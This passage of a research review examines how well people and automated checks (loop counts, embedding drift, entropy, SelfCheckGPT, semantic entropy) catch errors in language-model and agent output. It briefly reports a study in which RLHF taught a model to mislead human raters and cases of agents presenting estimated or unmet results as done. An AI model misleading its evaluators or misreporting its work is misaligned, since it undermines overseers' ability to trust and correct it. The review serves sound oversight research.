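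These results don't establish that people notice errors better when the verdict is right. With about 100 people in each group, a 4% false-alarm rate is only about four people, and a few more false alarms would lower all three d-primes in that half. Also, a participant who rejected a wrong verdict and then flagged the clean argument for it may have had a point, even though the study counts this as a false alarm. Even when the verdict was right, participants did not flag 69% of omissions.

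Readers also flagged fewer arguments when the wording was confident. The researchers gave each argument a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one or a confident one ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Readers flagged 50.4% of the hedged arguments, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include arguments without errors, because the rate for flawed ones alone averaged about 58%. They therefore show that confident wording makes readers less likely to flag an argument, but not whether it makes them less able to recognise an error.

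The same kind of shift may have occurred in a study of news articles. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, had 89 people rate ten true articles about South Africa and ten versions that GPT-4o had falsified. South Africans judged the true articles more accurately than the other participants did, but the false ones less accurately. They gave higher credibility ratings overall (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.04), so their familiarity with the country apparently made them more trusting rather than better at telling true articles from false ones.

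### Models given the same items

Park and colleagues also gave the arguments to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them to find errors. Like the people, the models were worst at finding omissions. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions, but only 30–68% of omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that the six models wrote themselves, although GPT-5.2 labelled the errors for that count.

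The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. When asked the same general question as the human readers, the judge (a model assessing another model's text) caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean arguments, a d-prime of 0.35. With definitions of the three errors, it caught 79% of omissions at the same false alarm rate, which raised d-prime to 1.65. When it was also told to check whether a necessary premise was missing, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean arguments, and d-prime fell to 1.3. It also became worse at finding contradictions and inventions. The human participants never received the definitions, so the experiment can't show whether a short briefing would have helped them as much.

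### Explanations that persuade

People do even worse when they have to judge whether an answer is true and know little about the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The multiple-choice answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and the trivia answers from GPT-4o. With ordinary explanations, readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.3. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models. Confidence scores calculated from the models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

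Longer explanations made readers more confident but no more accurate. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across all the models, average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the third kind, a difference too small to favor either. When readers overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

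Readers respond to expressions of doubt, and this can help them notice errors. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data using only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence. Readers' estimates then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. Park and colleagues, by contrast, assigned tone at random in their experiment, so a confident sentence was no guide to whether the reasoning was sound.

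An explanation can also leave readers worse off than no explanation, though explanations helped overall in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Crowd workers judged as true or false claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. They were right 59% of the time with no help, 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT and 73% with passages from Wikipedia. The explanations took less than half as long to read as the passages.

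When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, readers who saw its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for readers with no help and 54% for readers with the passages. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they noticed nothing unusual. Showing readers one explanation for the claim and one against it reduced the problem, but readers who saw both still did no better overall than those with the passages. The model was GPT-3.5, and today's models give wrong explanations less often, but a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may still mislead readers in the same way.

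Training may make errors harder for readers to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, so a wrong answer that looks right can be rewarded too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made the model better at convincing people that it was right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

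More recent work has begun to treat the problem as a property of the model. *Justified or Just Convincing? Error Verifiability as a Dimension of LLM Quality* (2026) tested readers on mathematical answers with written justifications. Its readers were all students who had passed a six-question test of judging such answers and locating the wrong step, so they probably find more errors than an ordinary user would. The studies by Park, Steyvers and Si all used finished models, so they can't show whether current training methods still have the effect that Wen and colleagues found.

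### Long reasoning and agent runs

Reasoning models write far more than the short arguments in these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) annotated 13 reasoning traces that averaged about 156 sentences each. In a separate survey, they gave nine experienced users a trace containing errors and asked them to understand it, find the wrong steps and explain the causes.

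To find mistakes, one user started with the plan, another went to the main assumptions and results, and a third checked wherever the model repeated itself. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they could not follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions, because the model corrected itself, branched off or went back to change earlier steps. They also ran out of ways to check, and fell back on web searches and their own knowledge.

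Such a trace can mislead readers. In a later trial of Chen and colleagues' tool, which flags suspect steps automatically, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out how many times a certain New York Yankees player batted in 1977. Early in the trace, it qualified its statistics with phrases like "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". Later, it repeated them as established facts, although it had found no new evidence. Someone who started reading halfway through would have seen no sign of doubt.

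Dense material may also tire readers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. The participants relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. A better layout may help a little. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), readers of interactive explanations were more accurate than readers of plain text for most types of error, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single type.

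The best recent evidence on how well people notice errors in an agent's work comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks missed. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

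In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code left out refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, they ran a targeted test that produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant.

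Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Seeing an obvious failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, and that second figure comes from only six people. The fix rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

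*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In one task from the first study, the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. In six attempts it could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

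For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the run. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from two right answers that they had rejected only with the ordinary display. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers had put a green tick beside every requirement that the run listed as met, even if it wasn't, and the ticks may have reassured people.

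None of these error rates comes from a long document. Even for agents, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research has only begun to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings, and that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. The rates for short arguments and small programs are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer would catch in a forty-page report.

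### Finding where a text changes

The closest classic experiment on whether readers can spot where a text starts to go wrong is by Dugan and colleagues (2023). They gave people passages that began with human writing and continued with a machine's, and asked where the change happened. Schlippe and colleagues report that people found the exact point in only 23.4% of cases, although in 72.3% they picked a sentence the machine had written. Irrelevant content and common-sense mistakes were better clues than grammar.

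Dugan and colleagues' readers were looking for a change of author, which is different from looking for the point where a text loses its support. The first machine-written sentence may be true. In the Pettifer biography, a model wrote all 12 claims, so there is no change of author to find. The facts go wrong after claim 4 but the style stays the same, so being good at recognising machine prose would not help a reader find the drift point.

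### What a reader can do

Since omissions are so easy to miss, it makes sense for the reader to list what the conclusion needs before starting to read, then look for each item. For the aquarium task, the list would include a youth price from the aquarium's own website. Park and colleagues tested this kind of instruction only on a model judge, which found more omissions but also raised many more false alarms. In the closest test on people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants a list of requirements and assumptions, which saved time but didn't help them catch more wrong answers. However, the participants didn't have to write the list themselves.

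It is also sensible to check premises before conclusions, starting with those that later claims depend on, like claim 5 in the Pettifer biography. None of these experiments compared readers who did this with readers who did not, but two results offer some indirect support. Si and colleagues' readers were misled less by source passages than by a wrong explanation, and most of the programmers who ran a test aimed at a specific requirement found the defect. However, the better programmers may have been more likely to run such tests.

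A reader can also judge the reasoning before looking at the verdict. The idea follows from how verdicts affected flagging in Park and colleagues' experiment, which did not test it because every participant saw the verdict. If a welcome verdict mainly makes readers less willing to flag errors, hiding it should make them apply the same standard whether or not they like the conclusion, but it would not necessarily make them better at recognising errors. Chatbots often put the answer in the first line, so the reader has to skip it and come back to it after the explanation.

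## Warning signs within a single text

Software can check a finished text in seconds, without sources or further queries to the model that wrote it. The checks that need the least compute count repeated wording, compare the meanings of passages, look for contradictions or use the probabilities the model gave its tokens. None of them measures truth, so each one helps only when a loss of support for the text's claims also changes what the check measures.

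### Repeated wording

The simplest check counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) marks a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. By this rule, a 1.5B version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its answers to competition mathematics problems at low temperature, and the 32B version in 37%.

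Such a strict rule will hardly ever flag ordinary prose, but it would miss a list like the one in the Queen Suthida biography, which repeats "a former" with a different noun each time. A looser rule would catch that list, but it would also flag many tables, enumerations and pieces of code that repeat themselves for good reason.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested several rules for detecting loops in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens, and each rule was set to flag about 5% of healthy responses. Two rules that measure how much of the recent text repeats earlier text caught 93% to 100% of the loops. Their median first alarm came 148 to 301 tokens after the loop began, since a phrase can't repeat until the model has written it once. No text rule gave advance warning much more often than random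 alarms would.

For most purposes that delay is harmless. The median loop ran for 3,000 to 3,700 tokens before it hit the limit, so stopping at the alarm would still save roughly nine-tenths of the waste. The false alarms are a bigger nuisance. One model, Apertus, produced 116 loops in about 3,650 responses, and a rule with a 4.8% false alarm rate would flag roughly 170 healthy responses as well as all the loops. Simply checking whether a response had run to the limit caught every loop with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. (This is partly by construction, because the researchers counted a loop only if it lasted until the limit.)

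A model can also repeat the same ideas before it repeats the same wording, and an n-gram count misses that earlier stage. Pipis and colleagues describe a small model that kept re-deriving the same fact about a word puzzle and only later got stuck on a single statement. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) saw the same order in a 14B model, whose sentences cycled through a few meanings while the words still varied.

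Loops are rare in stronger models. Duan and colleagues chose 700 problems to provoke them. On these problems, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped about 5% of the time in thinking mode, compared with 62% for the worst open model. Neither Claude nor Gemini looped on a 2025 mathematics contest. Because such models rarely loop, finding no repetition in their text is weak evidence that the text is sound.

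### Similarity in meaning

To compare meanings, software uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a piece of text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow in space that list a describes. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. A drift check compares each passage with the one before it, or with the task, and flags low scores.

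Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a text is about plants and one for how much it is about universities. The task is to describe the life and career of the botanist Joan Pettifer.

| Text | Plants | Universities | Similarity to previous claim | Similarity to task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Claim 5: degree at Edinburgh (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.9 | | 0.86 |
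| Claim 6: doctorate at Edinburgh (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Claim 7: Edinburgh professor supervised her (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Claim 8: her speciality was mosses (right) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

For claims 7 and 8, a · b is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.53. The lengths are 0.94 and 0.91, so the similarity is 0.53 ÷ (0.94 × 0.91) = 0.62.

Claim 8 stands out in both columns, and it is the only true claim of the four. It stands out because the biography has moved on from her education to her research, which is normal for a biography. Changing Edinburgh to Leeds would correct claim 5 but barely change its numbers.

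### A precedent in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have scored speech in this way for nearly two decades. Some patients with schizophrenia drift from one idea to another until a listener can't follow them. *Towards a temporospatial framework for measurements of disorganization in speech* (Holmlund, Chandler and colleagues, 2022) discusses a well-known example from a patient asked about the energy crisis: "They're destroying too many cattle and oil just to make soap." In the embedding used in the paper, "cattle" has a similarity of 0.43 to "farm" but only 0.18 to "soap".

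In 2007, Elvevåg and colleagues proposed four comparisons: between one word and another, between larger units of the same speech, between an answer and its question, and between an answer and other people's answers to the same question. For interviews, they compared the answer with the question, according to *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia*. In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (2015), Bedi and colleagues compared successive sentences. When they deliberately disordered texts, both the average and the lowest similarity between neighbouring sentences fell. The lowest similarity is more useful for finding where a text drifts, because it comes from a specific pair of sentences.

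The procedure applies directly to language models, with the task replacing the interviewer's question. The reason for expecting it to work applies less well, because a model that has lost the facts usually still connects each phrase to the next, unlike a person whose speech has derailed.

The measure has also turned out to be weaker than psychiatrists assumed. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) compared 131 automatic measures with expert ratings of coherence for about 6,300 English, Danish and Chinese texts. Only six measures correlated consistently with the ratings in all three languages, and all six correlations were weak. The six included average similarity between sentences but not between neighbouring words. The word measure gives the scrambled "fox tree jumped over the a" a higher score (0.194) than "A fox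 jumped over the tree" (0.160). Some of the weakness may come from the ratings, since the English experts often disagreed.

Repetition can also mislead a drift check that uses similarity scores. In Holmlund and colleagues' example, the patient's second "soap" makes that part of the speech look more connected because it is identical to the first. A model stuck in a loop would get nearly perfect scores, so the check has to flag unusually high scores as well as low ones.

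### False answers that stay on topic

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tested how well embeddings separate right answers from wrong ones by measuring how often a question was closer to a right answer than to a wrong one. Guessing would be correct half the time. On 500 questions from HaluEval, a standard benchmark, four embedding models were correct 88% to 97% of the time. On 212 questions with wrong answers that a person had written from memory, they were correct 69% to 78% of the time.

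The benchmark was easier because its wrong answers were much less similar to the right ones. The average similarity was 0.10 to 0.78 on HaluEval, depending on the embedding model, and 0.72 to 0.92 for the human-written answers. Marín had also matched the lengths of the right and wrong answers in the new set, so that a detector couldn't use length to identify the wrong ones.

Marín argues that HaluEval's wrong answers are easier to detect because ChatGPT wrote them on request, and text written to be false carries traces of the instruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote false answers on request, to the same 212 questions, and they were about as hard to detect as the human ones, with success rates of 73% to 76%. The choice of questions and the style of HaluEval's answers probably explain much of the gap.

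Success depended heavily on the subject. It was 88% in fields where a wrong explanation tends to bring in vocabulary foreign to the topic. For example, when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the writer described the repair of misfolded proteins. Success was only 57% in fields with standard phrasing, such as programming, where a wrong account of the database command GROUP BY used the same terms as a right one. The Edinburgh claim is an extreme case of this, since it differs from the truth by one name. On TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, the false answers were more similar to the questions than the true answers were, and similarity had an AUROC of 0.365, worse than guessing.

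Even 69% to 78% is optimistic for practical use, because the software compared a right answer with a wrong one in each trial, whereas an observer has only one answer to judge. The human-written answers also all came from one person.

### Drift scores for dialogues and agents

Two recent systems try to track whether a model departs from its task or standing instructions over many turns. One is the Intent Drift Score, from *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* (2025), which combines signals about meaning, structure and timing into one number for a dialogue. The number moves in only one direction as the dialogue grows, so later turns can't cancel an alarm or restore the score of a conversation that left the task and returned to it.

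In tests on dialogues and planning tasks, the score correlated with human ratings at above 0.82 and identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE. Those metrics measure word overlap and were designed for translations and summaries, so outperforming them at this task is an easy standard to meet. The correlation also doesn't measure how many conversations without drift the score would flag.

Nautilus Compass is a tool for coding agents such as Claude Code. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes how it compares each request from the user with short sentences about good and bad working habits. One of the bad ones is "I hardcode the API key into the file because the project is small". The score is

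drift score = average similarity to the 3 closest good sentences − average similarity to the 3 closest bad ones

with weights that users can adjust through feedback. A low score triggers an alert, which the tool adds to the agent's instructions.

The wording of the sentences mattered more than the choice of embedding model. The AUROC on 100 test requests Wang had written was 0.51 when the sentences were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of actions raised it to 0.79. It reached 0.92 after Wang added ten sentences based on requests the tool had misjudged in the same test, so that figure is unreliable. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 on requests from real sessions, but according to its evaluation section, those results are still to come.

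The larger limitation is that the tool reads the user's requests and not the agent's work, so it can miss a test result that the agent invents after an innocent request. The alerts also had little effect on behaviour. Across six models and 20 risky requests, the average safety score given by a judge went from 0.83 to 0.84. Resistance to false claims about past agreements improved from 0.80 to 0.87, but with four behaviours measured, one such improvement could be chance.

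### Contradictions between sentences

A contradiction test uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The test should catch Iggy Azalea's two birth dates however far apart they appear in the text, provided the software compares the two sentences that contain them.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when a text has many claims. A text with n claims has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 66 for the Pettifer biography and 19,900 for a report with 200 claims. If the model wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand as a contradiction, it would raise about 20 false alarms on that report.

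Marín gave a small NLI model the same human-written answers, and its AUROC was 0.536, barely better than guessing. On TruthfulQA it was 0.311, apparently because the false answers there are short and confident while the true ones are longer and more hedged. But the model was comparing answers with questions, and a wrong answer seldom contradicts its question. These results are a good reason not to use an NLI model to check facts without sources, but they give little evidence about how well it finds contradictory sentences within a document.

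### Token probabilities

Where the provider releases token probabilities, an observer can also measure how uncertain the model was at each step. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If the model gives Leeds 0.5, Edinburgh 0.4 and Glasgow 0.1 when it writes claim 5, the entropy is 0.94. If it then gives Edinburgh 0.97 and Leeds 0.03 in claim 6, the entropy is only 0.13. Entropy can therefore point to the first error and return to normal for the errors built on it. It can also be high where nothing is at stake, such as a choice between "studied" and "took her degree".

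Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, turn these values into a Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). They collect answers that a judge has labelled as sound and pool the entropies of all their tokens. F(z) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of z or less. The score for a new answer is

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy))

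If an answer's mean entropy is above 64% of the reference values and its highest entropy is above 99% of them, its score is √(0.64 × 0.99) = 0.80. Answers with higher scores are more suspect. The method also works without labels when the calibration answers contain few hallucinations.

The score's rates of false alarms and missed hallucinations provably fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the entropies in a sound answer are independent draws from one distribution, and that those in a hallucinated answer come from another with a higher mean and maximum. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't strictly hold, and that no test of this kind can work if a model is equally confident when right and when wrong. The Pettifer biography breaks the assumptions in another way, because it mixes sound and unsound claims in one text.

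The guarantee is also loose at realistic lengths. For an answer of m tokens, the bound on the false alarm rate is

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² ÷ (ln d)²)

where μ₀ is the mean entropy of sound answers, μ is the mean entropy used to set the threshold and d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a threshold 0.2 above the normal mean, the bound doesn't fall to 5% until the answer is about 5,200 tokens long. The experiments capped answers at 256 tokens.

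Those experiments covered ten models and eight sets of questions with short answers. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, CES had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.79. Perplexity, a much older measure based on the average probability of the tokens the model chose, scored within about 0.02 of CES on the same questions. The researchers used the same answers to calibrate CES and to test it, so its performance on new answers may be lower.

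A long report would cause more trouble. If 500 sound tokens were independent draws, the highest entropy among them would exceed 99% of the reference values 99.3% of the time, so the half of the formula that uses this maximum would stop being informative. One uncertain university name would also hardly change the average. Scoring each sentence separately might help, but CES loses power below about ten tokens. Villani and colleagues leave long texts to future work.

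In a loop, low entropy is a warning sign. Duan and colleagues found that entropy falls towards zero once a loop begins, because the model becomes almost certain what comes next. De Negri and colleagues used unusually low entropy to detect loops and caught 84% to 100% of them. CES counts low entropy as a good sign, so it would tend to score loops well.

An observer without the original probabilities can have another model calculate perplexity from the text. He and colleagues did this with open models. Perplexity was one of their six consistent measures, and its correlation with rated coherence in English, −0.36, was slightly stronger than that of any of the other five. However, it measures how improbable the text is under the second model, which may differ from the first model's uncertainty.

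### Which forms of drift these checks catch

| Form of drift | Repetition count | Similarity | Contradiction test | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Yes, once the wording repeats | Only if it also flags very high scores | No | Yes, if it flags very low values |
| Leaving the topic | No | Often, but it also flags proper changes of topic | No | No |
| Self-contradiction | No | No | Yes, if it compares the right pair | Only if the model was unsure |
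| Unsupported fact | No | Only if the vocabulary changes too | Only if another sentence conflicts | Only if the model was unsure |

The checks work best on loops, which a reader would notice anyway, and worst on unsupported facts. In the Pettifer biography, the repetition count and the contradiction test would find nothing, and the similarity check would flag the true claim about mosses. Token entropy would have a fair chance of flagging claim 5, where the model's probability was split between Leeds and Edinburgh, but a much smaller chance of flagging claims 6, 7 and 11, which follow from it.

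## Sampling again and comparing the answers

When the model wrote claim 5 of the Pettifer biography, it gave Leeds a probability of 0.5 and Edinburgh 0.4. An observer without the token probabilities can't see that split in the finished text but can estimate it by resampling. Pettifer took one degree at one university, so if the answers differ, at least one must be wrong. The main family of black-box detectors relies on this idea, and these detectors differ mostly in how they compare the answers.

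### Voting on the answer

Sampling repeatedly and comparing the answers began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning for the same problem 40 times, then kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. With Google's PaLM 540B, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between the stops. When the model picked the most likely token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the sampled solutions used different reasoning to reach the right answer, 25.

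A vote can pick the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right 30% of the time. The right answer still wins if the wrong ones are spread out, for example over seven answers with 10% each. But if a single wrong answer has 40% and the right one 30%, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

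Wang and colleagues also found that, on the mathematics problems, the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. The model's own probabilities were less useful. It gave its various solutions similar probabilities per token, and weighting the votes by those probabilities produced an accuracy of 74.1%, no better than a plain count. An observer who can't see the probabilities therefore loses no accuracy here by simply counting answers.

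For someone checking a finished text, the measure of doubt is often more useful than the vote, because the text already exists and the decision is whether to rely on it. (Despite its name, self-consistency gives no warning of self-consistent errors.)

The vote works only when each response has a short final answer that software can extract and match, such as 25. It doesn't work for biographies, because they have no final answer and two biographies of the same person will share almost no sentences.

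### Checking each sentence against new samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) extended the idea to whole passages in *SelfCheckGPT*. Their detector gives the model the original request again and checks how far each sentence of the first passage agrees with the new ones. They sampled 20 new passages at temperature 1 and tried five ways of making the comparison.

The simplest method to follow uses a second prompt to have a language model check whether each new passage supports each sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, if five of ten new biographies of Pettifer say she took her degree at Leeds, three say Edinburgh and two say Glasgow, then claim 5, which says Edinburgh, is unsupported by seven of the ten and scores 0.7. If the original text had said Leeds, the sentence would have scored 0.5.

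This version can't distinguish a passage that contradicts a sentence from one that doesn't address it. Claim 3, that Pettifer's father taught chemistry, is true, but if only two of the ten new biographies mention her father's job, it scores 0.8 and looks more suspect than the claim that names the wrong university. Minor true details are therefore likely to cause false alarms.

Another version uses an NLI model and averages the probability that each new passage contradicts the sentence. It compares only contradiction with entailment and omits the "neither" category, so a passage that never mentions Pettifer's father still gets a score, though not a very meaningful one. Of the other three versions, one measures how similar each sentence is to its closest match in every new passage. Another turns the text into multiple-choice questions and answers them from the new passages. The third builds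 a small word-frequency model from the new passages and looks for words that have a low probability under that model.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about subjects from Wikipedia. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 40% were entirely wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. SelfCheckGPT found the inaccurate sentences considerably better than methods based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. But a detector that flagged every sentence would have been right 73% of the time, because that many sentences contained errors. A current model makes far fewer errors in this kind of text, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

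### Semantic entropy

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's resampled answers are spread across different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. The method has four steps.

Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1. They treated the low-temperature answer as the model's best answer and wanted to predict whether it was correct.

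Next, software sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. It compares each answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other in the context of the question, the new one joins that group. An answer that fits no group starts its own. The comparison must include the question because "Leeds" alone doesn't state anything, but as a reply to "Where did she take her degree?" it means the same as "She studied at the University of Leeds." GPT-3.5 made these comparisons for short answers.

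The third step gives each group a probability. Where token probabilities are available, the software calculates the probability of each answer, adds up the probabilities within each group, and divides by the total so that the groups sum to 1. It bases each answer's probability on the average log-probability per token, because otherwise a long answer would get a much lower probability than a short one that says the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice. Without token probabilities, the software uses the share of answers in each group, a variant they call discrete semantic entropy.

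The last step is to put the group probabilities into the formula for token entropy, −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …). The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

Here are both versions for claim 5, using ten answers to the question of where Pettifer took her degree. The probabilities of the individual answers are invented.

| Meaning | Answers | Share by counting | Probability of each answer | Sum | Share by probability |
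|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 5 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| Edinburgh | 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Glasgow | 2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | **1.03** | | | **0.92** |

If all ten answers had named the same university, right or wrong, the entropy would have been 0. If they had all meant different things, it would have been ln 10, or 2.30.

Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 1.03 whether the biography says Leeds or Edinburgh, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores the two sentences differently. A high semantic entropy shows that the model is unreliable on this point, but the observer still has to look up the answer.

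### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple mathematics problems, with 400 test questions from each dataset. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They answered in single sentences, and the researchers used GPT-4 to check whether each answer matched the reference. Some datasets normally come with passages containing the answers, but the researchers removed these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them.

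| Method | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its own sampled answers and some solved examples, then judges whether its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Spread of exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The averages cover all 30 combinations of model and dataset. The gap of 0.1 between the two kinds of entropy arises because semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. For example, Llama 2 70B gave several differently worded answers to a question about refineries and power plants, all placing them in the industrial sector of construction. Ordinary entropy counted the varied wording as uncertainty, but semantic entropy did not. But when the researchers asked for the function of a protein called STARD10, each answer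 gave a different one, and both measures were high.

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The counting version did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities, which matches what Wang and colleagues found for votes. P(True) improved with model size, so the researchers suggested it might become more competitive for very capable models.

These scores cover every kind of mistake, including misconceptions that a model repeats each time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, the kind it was designed to detect. But people using the method want to know about all errors, so 0.79 is the relevant figure for them.

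### From one answer to a long text

Resampling a long text one sentence at a time doesn't work well. After the same opening, one sample may go on to Pettifer's family and another to her career, so the meanings differ even if the model knows all the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn the text into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer. For claim 5, one might be "Which university awarded her first degree?"
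3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. Software calculates the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

If more than half the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets the maximum score.

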